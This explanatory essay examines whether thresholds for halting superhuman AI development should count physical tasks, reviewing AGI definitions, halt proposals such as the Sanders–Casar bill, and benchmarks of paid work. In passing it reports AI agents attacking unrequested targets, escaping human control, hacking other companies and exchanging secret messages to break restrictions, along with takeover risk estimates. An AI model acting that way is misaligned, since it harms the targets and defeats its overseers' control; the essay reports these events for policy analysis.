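# Should thresholds for superhuman AI leave out physical tasks?

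## What does it mean to leave physical tasks out of a threshold?

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would stop the development of more capable systems once AI outperforms humans across most kinds of task. These proposals need a list of the tasks that count, and most authors leave out physical work. That choice determines whether a system without a useful body could trigger the stop, and so how early the stop might come.

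An AI system might do better than experts at mathematics, law and programming but be unable to assemble a flat-pack bookcase. It would be superhuman in three of those four domains, and so in most of them. If the list also included plumbing, nursing, cooking and bricklaying, and the system failed at all of them, the same system would be superhuman in only three of eight.

A real test comes fairly close to this example. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, has built a Furniture Assembly Benchmark in which AI models look for mistakes in half-built IKEA furniture. *AI vs IKEA* (2026), from the Greek news site Ethnos, reports that no model got everything right, though they are improving fast. In an earlier design, the researchers acted as the model's robot and followed its instructions almost literally, often with chaotic results. Neither version tests whether a machine can do the physical work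 itself. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) gives a recent result from Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots. Its robots completed 56% of trials of jobs such as folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, where a trial counted only if the robot finished the whole job. This is the company's own result, and an adult with the same success rate would not be considered an expert at housework.

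### Halts that depend on capability

In this debate, a halt is an agreed or legally required stop to developing more capable AI systems, and the trigger is the condition that starts the halt. In a capability-triggered halt, developers continue until tests show that a model has reached a stated level of ability, then stop either indefinitely or until some further condition is met.

The idea of a threshold is closely related to the if-then commitment, which the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) details. If a model has capability X, the tripwire, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. In the essay's main example, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The ideal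 test would have novices try to build the weapon, which nobody can allow, so testers use simpler approximations such as questions about biology and chemistry. They can also build in a buffer by acting once the tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

Sixteen AI developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, and companies have since published frameworks of roughly this kind, which name capabilities that would trigger measures such as a pause in deployment. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes these threshold definitions as largely qualitative. The promises can also vary in precision within a single document. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company that will halt model development if its models pass certain benchmark scores before its tests for dangerous capabilities are ready, which is a fairly precise trigger. The same company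 would delay or pause development "in the worst case" when risk passes a red line, but the reviewers fault it for giving no explicit threshold for that pause.

Other proposed halts do not depend on capability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent the early creation of superintelligent AI, has drafted an international agreement that restricts training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use. In MIRI's *Summary* (2026), runs above 10^22 operations require monitoring and those above 10^24 are illegal. An inspector can apply that rule without deciding whether furniture assembly is a domain. The question of whether to count physical tasks arises only if the trigger depends on what systems can do.

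Slowing down is also different from halting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues for "pacing" AI development. By this he means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. He says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress.

The Carnegie Endowment's tripwire covers one ability tied to one kind of harm. A generality threshold is much broader. An AI system meets it by outperforming humans across a stated range of tasks. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, traces the severe risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most cognitive work) to its expert-level ability to pursue arbitrary goals. The briefing then discusses biological weapons, cyber attacks,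 mass persuasion and loss of human control. A regulator who cannot guess which of these will come first may prefer a threshold based on a broad range of abilities. But such a range takes much more specifying than a single ability does.

### The parts of a generality threshold

A generality threshold has four parts: the set of tasks, the humans the system is compared with, the margin by which it must beat them, and the share of the tasks on which it must do so. Drafters often specify only one or two of these.

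The set of tasks is the part of a threshold most often left vague. A draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human-level performance in "most or all domains". It names a few domains that the phrase may include, but all of them are intellectual or social, so a reader cannot tell whether the phrase also covers physical tasks such as carpentry.

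*Position*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), gives the most careful account of which humans to compare a system with. It separates performance, how well a system does a task compared with people, from generality, the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level. Above the lowest level, the comparison is only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing uses people who are literate and fluent in English. A "Competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of those adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms them all. These choices matter quite a lot for the bookcase, because beating half of the people who have ever put one together is a lower bar than beating every professional fitter.

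Percentiles show little about how far a system surpasses humans. A system that is slightly better than the best human programmer and a system that does a year of that programmer's work in an afternoon both outperform 100% of humans. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, avoids this problem in software engineering by basing a milestone on a choice that employers might face. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this milestone, Automated Coder, as the point at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up using AI.

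Thresholds also differ in the share of tasks they require. Drafters treat "most", "virtually all" and "the vast majority" as nearly equivalent, but they aren't for a system with very uneven abilities. Even the DeepMind scheme, which requires a given level on "most" cognitive tasks, is incomplete. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* points out that it doesn't specify the tasks, how many of them make a system general, or how to establish the human benchmark. Morris told the magazine that finding the right tasks remains an active area of research.

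The dispute over robots concerns the task set, but its importance depends on the share. Suppose that physical tasks make up a fraction p of all the tasks on the full list, and that a system wins every cognitive task and no physical one. It then wins a share of 1 − p. If the rule requires a share s, the system crosses the line even with physical tasks included, provided that

1 − p ≥ s.

With p at 0.3, the system wins 70% of the full list. That meets a threshold of "most", read as more than half, so leaving out the physical tasks would not change the result. If the threshold is "virtually all", read as 95%, the system passes only when the physical tasks are left out. With p at 0.6, it wins 40% of the full list and fails both thresholds. These values of p are invented because there is no agreed census of human tasks. Counting by occupation, hours worked or wages paid would each give a different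 p.

Authors usually narrow the task set in one of three ways. Some count only cognitive tasks, which consist of mental work and need no physical skill. Others count remote tasks, which a person could do from elsewhere through a networked computer. Others count computer-based tasks, which a person does at a computer, wherever it is. The three sets overlap heavily but are not identical. For example, a technician at an isolated control-room terminal does computer-based work that is not remote.

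Definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks for reasons that had little to do with safety. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that could both read Shakespeare and grease a car. Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Morris and colleagues likewise mention the lag in physical abilities when they explain why their own scheme does not require such abilities. That is a sensible enough reason to leave robots out of a measure of progress, but it has no direct bearing on what an AI system could do to people.

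A cognitive-only threshold is a generality threshold that leaves out tasks requiring a body, while an all-task threshold counts them. If both require the same share of tasks, and AI keeps improving faster at cognitive tasks than physical ones, a system will cross the cognitive-only threshold first. Until that system or a successor crosses the all-task threshold, an all-task rule would let developers keep building systems that are even better at research, persuasion and breaking into computers. The all-task rule would act too late if those systems are dangerous, but the cognitive-only rule would stop useful work unnecessarily if their inability to do physical tasks makes them harmless. Some AI researchers worry that red lines of any sort could stop useful work. One of those interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) warned that setting them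 too early could handicap beneficial development.

### Intelligence, danger and the decision to halt

People who argue about the flat-pack system are often asking different questions. One person wants to know whether it is generally intelligent, another whether it is dangerous, and a third whether its arrival should trigger a halt. Answering one of these questions does not settle the other two.

Morris and colleagues hold that physical ability adds to a system's generality but is not a prerequisite for AGI. That seems right as a claim about intelligence. A person paralysed from the neck down has general intelligence by any ordinary standard, and it would be odd to hold a machine to a stricter one. Their scheme is mainly for comparing models and tracking progress. They also hope that shared definitions will help with risk assessment and give policymakers clear criteria, but they did not set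 out to find the point at which development should stop.

How dangerous a system is depends on what it can do and on what it or its users are trying to do, so it can be dangerous long before it is general. The weapons adviser in the Carnegie Endowment's example needs expertise in only one area, and the malicious novice does the physical work. Amodei's example is entirely digital. In an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents carried out cyber attacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, though they did minimal damage. Amodei fears that a more capable swarm with a similar degree of misalignment (pursuing ends its developers did not intend) could have been catastrophic, and that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A system can also become more general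 without becoming noticeably more dangerous, as when a robot learns to fold towels.

A trigger for a halt has to work as a rule, so officials must be able to tell in time that a system has met the condition. A definition can describe the danger well and still work badly as a trigger. The draft treaty in If Anyone Builds It's *Article II* defines artificial superintelligence as AI whose superhuman cognitive performance would let it plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. This describes very directly what people fear, and it includes physical skill only so far as the destruction would require it, but it is awkward as a trigger. Hernandez (2025), in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, objects as a lawyer that a ban defined by extinction cannot take effect until the harm has happened, when no one is left to enforce it. The objection slightly overstates the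 problem with the treaty's wording, which concerns what a system *could* do, and an assessor might in principle judge that beforehand. But no one can run the test, so the practical complaint stands. Hernandez would rather copy nuclear agreements, which set limits on precursors, such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium.

The researchers interviewed about red lines described a specification problem: the more exactly anyone defines a threshold, the less closely it matches the risk it should capture. Furniture assembly, for example, would make an exact test because it is easy to check whether a bookcase stands up, but the result would be almost no evidence of whether the same system could run a botnet.

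Concerns about timing can favor a threshold that doesn't measure general ability at all. Lifland and colleagues want aggressive pacing to begin at roughly Automated Coder, a milestone that covers a single profession. They place it well before Top-Expert-Dominating AI, their term for a system that beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In their figures, which they offer only as an example, the two milestones are 1.5 years apart at full speed, and going at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Anyone who finds those numbers even roughly plausible will think that a cognitive-only threshold set at expert dominance comes too late, and that one that also includes physical tasks comes even later.

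People who agree about what AI can do may still disagree about whether to halt its development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that AI is surpassing human abilities in domain after domain, but in the same passage calls stopping or pausing its development infeasible and undesirable. Amodei argues that the benefits are too great, that authoritarian states must not get there first, and that safe development is possible. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, answered a day later that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland would also rather cap the computing power that companies use for such research than block models once they reach a capability threshold. The two disagree about how many years safety work needs and whether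 it can succeed without an agreement with China.

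## What do definitions and halt proposals say about physical tasks?

Researchers were defining general intelligence in terms of "cognitive" tasks more than twenty years before the word appeared in a bill in the US Congress. They used it to describe a research goal, whereas people drafting halt proposals now use it to set a legal threshold. These drafters usually don't explain why the threshold excludes physical work, and some leave open whether it does.

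### From factory floors to cognitive tasks

The best-known early test of machine intelligence, the imitation game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, involves no physical tasks. A person reads text and tries to tell whether a human or a machine produced it. The term "artificial general intelligence" originally covered more physical work. Morris and colleagues trace it to a 1997 article on military technologies by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

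Much of the work in a factory or an army is lifting, loading, welding and repairing, so a system that only produced text would have trouble meeting Gubrud's definition. But he did not require the system to have a body of its own. His last condition covers only the phases that need a human intelligence, and a system that ran a plant through its existing cranes and machine tools might satisfy it. His wording is still closer to an all-task threshold than most later wording, because "essentially any phase" means nearly all of them.

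The term became popular for a different reason. Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that in the late 1990s and early 2000s, some computer scientists were frustrated that their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess, and wanted a name for the older goal of broadly capable, humanlike machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as "a pejorative" that made work look frivolous unless it aimed at a system that could do everything humans could do.

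"Everything humans could do" would presumably include physical tasks such as greasing a car. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term "AGI" among computer scientists from 2001, described it more narrowly as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Morris and colleagues object that this leaves open which tasks and which people, but a machine could meet the definition without doing any physical tasks.

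Physical tests survived all the same. The coffee test, which people often attribute to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and which Morris and colleagues date to 2010, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. In 2022 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, proposed five tasks for judging whether a system is an AGI:

- understanding a movie
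- understanding a novel
- working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines
- converting mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form

Of the five tasks, only cooking requires a body. If a system must pass all five, the outcome depends on robotics, but if a majority is enough, it can skip cooking and still score 80%. Morris and colleagues think that failing some of these tasks may show that a system is not an AGI, but they doubt that passing all of them would show that it is.

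These dates fit only loosely with Mitchell's view that common definitions dropped physical tasks because robots were clumsy. Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for people are hard for machines, dates from 1988, nine years before Gubrud wrote about industrial operations. Both kitchen tests came years after Legg and Goertzel had settled on cognitive tasks. Physical and cognitive definitions seem to have coexisted for a long time while the cognitive ones became the usual choice. Mitchell is right, though, that common definitions leave out physical tasks, since most of the definitions that Morris and colleagues reviewed concern nonphysical ones.

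The definition of AGI in OpenAI's 2018 charter is the hardest to classify. It describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which doesn't exclude physical work such as nursing and bricklaying. Morris and colleagues concede in a footnote that the charter might imply robotics, but they infer from OpenAI's closing of its robotics research division in 2021 that the company did not intend this. That is weak evidence, because the closure came three years after the charter and a company can drop research that it still expects somebody to need. Morris and colleagues also match the charter to the "Exceptional" level of their own scale, which counts only nonphysical tasks, so the comparison already assumes the narrower reading.

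Read literally, OpenAI's charter sets an all-task threshold that covers all paid work, including physical work, and requires an AI system to outperform humans at most of it. Whether a system needs robots to meet this threshold depends on how much economically valuable work requires a body. That share is p in the earlier inequality, 1 − p ≥ s, with each task weighted by its economic value. If p is below one half, a system that outperformed humans at all desk work but no manual work would still meet OpenAI's definition.

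Other authors do not mention physical ability. Murray Shanahan (2015) wrote of AI that can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human. Mustafa Suleyman's "Modern Turing Test" gives an AI system several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million, which it could do by trading shares or by paying a builder to renovate houses. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models were already AGIs because they could handle so many topics, tasks and languages. Their definition let a chatbot qualify without any physical ability.

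### The reasons in *Levels of AGI*

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris and colleagues, is unusual in giving reasons for excluding physical tasks. The third of its six principles is that a definition should cover cognitive tasks and metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask a human for help, but not physical ones. Morris and colleagues observe that most definitions already concern cognitive tasks, by which they mean nonphysical ones, and that physical abilities seem to lag behind. They acknowledge that an AI system may need a body to acquire the knowledge of the world that some cognitive tasks require. Embodiment could then be critical to some paths toward AGI, they say, but it still would not be part of the definition.

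The first of these reasons is an appeal to convention. The second concerns timing. A lag in robotics affects when a system would pass a physical test, but not whether the test belongs in the definition. Someone could equally take the lag to show that AI is not yet general. The principle rests on a judgment that generality comes in degrees, and that physical skill adds to it without being necessary. Legg is one of the paper's eight authors, so the scheme unsurprisingly keeps the kind of definition that he and Goertzel had popularized.

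The scale does not quite match the principle it follows from. If physical ability increases generality, the scale cannot record the increase, because its "General" column covers a "wide range of non-physical tasks". A model that learned to cook in any kitchen would get no higher rating. The fifth principle, that testers should choose real-world tasks that people value in a broad sense, also fits awkwardly with the third, because people value a great deal of physical work. These are small faults in a tool for tracking research, but a regulator who used the scale would give the same rating to two systems of equal mental ability even if one of them also ran a fleet of capable robots.

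The fourth principle raises another difficulty. Morris and colleagues want to measure potential rather than deployment, since laws and customs may keep a capable system out of use. But a model might be able to control a robot arm expertly and not have one. The lack of an arm could count as a missing ability or only as an obstacle to deployment. Morris and colleagues don't have to choose, because of their third principle, but anyone who drafts an all-task threshold will have to decide whether the tester supplies the robot.

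The paper addresses safety mainly in a remark about the order in which a system gains skills. Morris and colleagues warn that a system may be dangerous if it has strong knowledge of chemical engineering before it has strong ethical reasoning. Both skills are cognitive, and the warning does not depend on the system's physical abilities. It supports watching cognitive skills closely, but Morris and colleagues don't offer it as a reason to leave out physical ones.

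The scale's top level, "Artificial Superintelligence", describes a system that outperforms every human across the range of nonphysical tasks. The scale therefore defines "superintelligence", the word most halt proposals use, by cognitive ability alone.

### How four halt proposals treat the body

Definitions written for researchers cause problems when they are used in law. Mitchell told Scientific American that different definitions of AGI could change how governments' policies apply. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, thought it "simply impossible" to write a regulation that fits all of them. Four proposals to stop or restrict AI development use the term "superintelligence" instead, but they have much the same problem.

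The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) is a public appeal with more than 71,000 signatures. MIRI's draft agreement and the separate draft treaty for a global compute cap are models for international law. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is the only one of the four before a legislature. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the bill's definitions. The bill would also ban systems that show certain warning signs, which Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) describes in detail.

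| Proposal | Wording about ability | Treatment of physical tasks | Operative trigger | Could robotics change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute statement | "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" | The word "cognitive" excludes them | None: the prohibition would start at once | No |
| MIRI draft agreement | Superhuman cognitive performance that would allow a system to destroy humanity | They count only so far as the destruction requires them | Training runs above 10^24 operations | No |
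| Compute cap treaty | Exceeds human level in "most or all domains" | Silent | A limit on computing power | No |
| Sanders–Casar bill, first limb | Beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks | "Cognitive" excludes physical performance | A system that fits the description | Very unlikely |
| Sanders–Casar bill, second limb | Able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | They count so far as carrying out the plan requires them | A system that fits the description | Yes |
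| Sanders–Casar bill, precursor traits | Automating AI research, hacking, deceiving humans and others | No mention of bodily skill in the traits that journalists describe | Any one listed trait | No |
| Sanders–Casar bill, pause | None | Irrelevant | Enactment, for systems trained on 10^25 or more operations | No |

The Future of Life Institute's signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" without defining superintelligence in the call itself. A context paragraph above the call gives a rough definition when it describes what many leading AI companies aim to build. As a generality threshold, this definition is unusually complete because it specifies the type of task (cognitive), the comparison group (all humans), the margin (significant) and the share of tasks (essentially all). But someone who read only the call could sign it while imagining a machine that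 also outperforms people at physical tasks such as surgery and roofing.

The ambiguity would have little practical effect, because the prohibition would apply without any system having to pass a test. It would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers would build superintelligence safely and controllably. Robots could become relevant at that stage, since scientists would presumably consider them when judging safety.

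The definition in MIRI's draft depends on what a system's cognition could bring about, so the machines within the system's reach might affect whether it qualifies. To enforce the limit, however, inspectors would count arithmetic operations. If a company used 10^23 operations to train a model for controlling robots, the run would be legal and subject to monitoring, just like a chatbot training run of the same size. Progress in robotics could make the drafters more or less worried, but it would not change the limit.

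The compute cap treaty works in a similar way, so the vagueness of "most or all domains" is less harmful than it looks. The phrase would matter more if someone used it on its own as a trigger. A lawyer would probably read it alongside the treaty's own examples, none of which are physical, and conclude that manual trades do not count. The words "or all" are redundant, because a system that outperforms humans in all domains also does so in most.

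### The two limbs of the Sanders–Casar bill

The sponsors of a bill to ban artificial superintelligence changed their definition of it within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from early September 2026, covered systems that equal or surpass people in "cognitive performance and capabilities" over "a broad range" of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. When they introduced the bill on September 23, the first part of the definition applied to a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) likewise describes a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability.

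Both changes make the standard stricter. A system that only equaled people would have met the earlier version but would not meet the later one. "Most" is also stricter than "a broad range", since thirty domains out of a hundred might well be a broad range but are not most of them.

In the sponsors' summary, "cognitive" describes the performance, not the domains, and Stan's account of the bill does the same. Which of the two it describes affects which domains are listed. Plumbing, for example, is partly mental work, such as figuring out why the pressure has dropped, which pipe to replace and whether to shut off the water first. One official might exclude plumbing as physical work, while another might include it but grade only the diagnosis. Both would be applying a cognitive-only threshold, since neither would test physical ability, but the second official's list of domains would be longer.

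The summary's phrase "and capabilities" is slightly more ambiguous. A lawyer could argue that "cognitive" does not modify "capabilities" and that human capabilities include manual ones, but that reading seems strained in a law about superintelligence.

The second limb, by contrast, covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, which in the early summary included "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Planning is cognitive work, but carrying out the plan may involve moving and guarding things and keeping the power on. An assessor would have to estimate how much of that the system could do with machines and how much it could get people to do. Better robots could change the answer for a system that lacked human helpers. "Undermining" a government requires much less than overthrowing one, and a system might do it entirely through computer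 networks.

Because the two limbs are joined by "or", physical weakness has a limited effect on timing. Let T₁ be the date when a system first meets the cognitive limb and T₂ the date when one first meets the destruction limb. Some system then falls under the definition at

T = min(T₁, T₂).

Slow progress in robotics may push T₂ back, but it doesn't change T₁, so it cannot delay T beyond T₁. Fast progress matters only if it moves T₂ ahead of T₁. Suppose, with invented dates, that T₁ is 2028 and T₂ is 2031. T stays at 2028 if slow progress moves T₂ to 2040, but becomes 2027 if unexpectedly fast progress moves T₂ to that year. The system that met the definition in 2027 would still be short of superhuman cognition in most domains, but it would have enough machines to carry out a takeover.

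Sanders and Casar don't say why they base the first limb on cognition, but the events they cite suggest a reason. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* refers to AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. It also describes more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that found their own way onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages while they worked to break the company's restrictions. All of this happened on computers. The release also says that people have used AI to create new viruses, which involves physical work, but laboratory staff presumably did that work.

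### Precursor traits, the pause and the bill's prospects

A company could break the proposed law long before it built a superintelligence under either part of the definition. The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. Reason reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of them. The first is the capacity to automate AI research and development or greatly accelerate it, and another concerns hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three more: the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. A system could have any of these five without being able to move an object, including the weapons capacity, which concerns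 design and not manufacture.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that this part of the bill would outlaw AI that companies have already built. The sponsors' announcement described current models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI", which is very close to the first listed trait. Reason also cites a METR estimate from November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because researchers used AI. A system that automates the research would qualify at any speed, even if people could dispute whether a doubling is "great" acceleration.

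Reason's reading of the text is plausible, though the article is an opinion piece by an opponent, and a phrase in a press release does not determine how a court would read a statute. A judge might require a system to automate the whole research process, not just parts of it. If Reason's reading is even roughly right, the generality threshold would seldom matter, because the prohibition would take effect once AI could do one kind of cognitive work, and the sponsors believe it already can.

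Vague wording would be a serious problem here because the penalties are severe. Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, and Reason points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An engineer would want to know whether "most domains or tasks" includes the building trades before relying on a robot's poor physical skills as a defense. That defense would fail anyway under the precursor clause if the system could write better AI software.

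The bill's temporary pause comes closer to an ordinary halt, and it applies based on training compute rather than ability. Stan reports that it would cover systems trained on 10^25 or more operations, a limit ten times higher than the one in MIRI's draft. It would begin immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The pause would apply to a robot-control model above the limit, but work on a smaller one could continue unless it fell under one of the bans.

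The bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, has little chance of becoming law in its present form, and Cappelletti reported that it faced "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress. If it has not passed when that Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. In November, Casar told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, would be an important priority in the new Congress and might win some Republican support. The existing bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it, according to Reason. The narrower bill would not need a list of domains, so it would not have to address whether physical tasks count.

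### Exclusion and silence in a dispute

A developer whose system was about to cross a threshold would have good reason to look for gaps in the wording. If the rule counts only cognitive tasks, the developer cannot defend its system by pointing to physical tasks it fails at. If the rule says only "most domains", the developer can list many manual occupations, from roofing to dentistry, and argue that its system has beaten humans in fewer than half of all domains. The regulator would reply that the drafters obviously meant mental work, but with prison sentences at stake, a court might well give the developer the benefit of the doubt.

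A definition that doesn't say whether physical tasks count therefore tends, in practice, to favor those who want a later trigger, because physical domains are easy to name and current robots do badly in most of them. Drafters can exclude physical tasks by writing "cognitive domains" instead of "domains", but to include them they need to specify which tasks count, what equipment the system may use in the test, and whether it passes if it hires a person to do the task.

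## Where does cognitive work end and physical work begin?

If a threshold covers only "cognitive" tasks, officials have to decide which tasks that word excludes. "Remote" and "computer-based" would exclude slightly different ones. Whether a task is cognitive depends on the skill it takes, whether it is remote depends on where the worker has to be, and whether it is computer-based depends on the equipment. A mathematician's work fits all three terms and a roofer's fits none, so the choice of term makes no difference for much of the economy. It matters most for work done by controlling machines from a distance.

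### Six tasks under three labels

Here are six tasks, classified as a person would do them:

| Task | Cognitive? | Remote? | Computer-based? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless paper and pencil disqualify it |
| Designing an experiment | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Running the experiment by hand | No | No | No |
| Flying a drone by teleoperation | Disputable | Yes | Yes from a ground station, disputable with a handheld controller |
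| Operating a surgical robot from another city | No | Yes | Yes |
| Repairing a power line | No, apart from the diagnosis | No, unless the crew has a remotely controlled machine | No |

Writing a proof or designing an experiment is clearly cognitive work. Running an experiment by hand is physical work under every label, although the person doing it is also thinking and may change the plan because a liquid has turned cloudy.

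Drone piloting is harder to classify. Teleoperation is the control of a machine from a distance, by a person or by software, and a drone pilot does it by watching a screen and moving two small sticks. A video gamer makes much the same movements, and few people would call gaming physical work. But the pilot's actions can have direct physical effects, since the drone can carry a parcel or drop a grenade.

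Surgery shows most clearly that work done remotely at a computer isn't always cognitive. In 2001 surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg, using a robot they controlled from a computer console. The operation was not cognitive work, because a surgeon's dexterity is a physical skill by any ordinary standard.

Software makes the line even harder to draw. In robotic surgery, the console only turns the surgeon's hand movements into commands, which a program could send directly. The program would still have to recognize tissue, judge how hard to pull and react in time, but it would not need hands. An assessor who asked what skills the *software* needs could therefore call robotic surgery cognitive. By the same reasoning, almost everything a robot does would be cognitive, since every robot controller is a program that takes in data and sends out commands. Drafters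 who want "cognitive" to exclude physical work should probably say that it refers to the skills a human would need.

A threshold based on remote tasks still includes some physical work. A remote task is one that a person could do from elsewhere through a networked computer, and piloting a robot over a network fits that definition. Any physical job becomes remote once somebody builds a suitable machine and connects it. If a utility buys a truck with a remotely controlled arm, repairing a power line becomes a remote task, even though AI has not changed.

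How much this matters depends on what share of tasks the rule requires. A system that is excellent at contracts and code but clumsy with a robot arm could easily outperform people at most remote tasks, but it might not do so at virtually all of them. Each new kind of remotely controlled machine would make that stricter threshold harder to meet. Excluding any task that controls a physical machine would avoid the problem, but it would also exclude the work of people who run electricity grids and dams from control rooms. A regulator would be unwise to ignore an AI system that had become better than people at that work.

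### Where existing tests draw the line

Two benchmarks of paid work come fairly close to what a test for a cognitive-only threshold would need. The question of teleoperation doesn't arise in either, because the worker always delivers files.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations. They began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector they looked for the occupations that earn the most in total wages and are "predominantly digital". To decide which occupations are digital, they took the tasks listed for each one in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and had the language model GPT-4o label every task as digital or not. An occupation qualified if

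Σ wᵢdᵢ ≥ 0.60,

where dᵢ is 1 for a digital task and 0 for any other, and wᵢ is the task's weight. The weights add up to 1 within an occupation, and they reflect how frequent, important and relevant workers rate each task.

An occupation can therefore be up to 40% non-digital by weight and still count. The test then leaves out the non-digital part, because its 1,320 tasks include only work that a person can do on a computer. Audio and video technicians are among the 44 occupations. In one of their tasks, which Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces, a technician for a touring band has to draw a one-page plan of the stage showing every microphone and monitor, but doesn't have to carry any equipment. A high score on the "44 occupations" measures performance only on the desk work within them.

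The filter also removes some work that isn't physical. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that involve communication between people, extensive tacit knowledge, personal data or proprietary software. GDPval therefore covers drafting a contract but not negotiating one, although negotiation is also cognitive work.

Professionals with experience in the occupation compare the AI's work with a human expert's without being told which is which. When OpenAI published the test in 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). Both figures include ties, so neither is the share of tasks on which AI *outperforms* experts. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, has since run newer models on the same tasks in its own version of the test. Claude Opus 5.5 led in late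 November with a rating of 1866, on a scale that sets another AI model at 1600. These ratings rank models against each other and don't show how often they beat a person.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on remote freelance projects. It started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and dropped those that need physical labor, such as local photography. It also dropped work that needs a team or conversations with the client, such as tutoring, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. The final 240 projects come from 23 categories and include architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the original freelancer's.

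In one of the index's projects, a client wants an engagement ring redesigned around a stone of a different cut. The agent has to produce a 3D model and realistic images, but a jeweler would have to make the ring. The index includes no drone piloting, although that is remote labor in the ordinary sense. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) studies automation through more than 6,000 text-based tasks derived from O*NET, a still narrower scope that excludes even the ring design.

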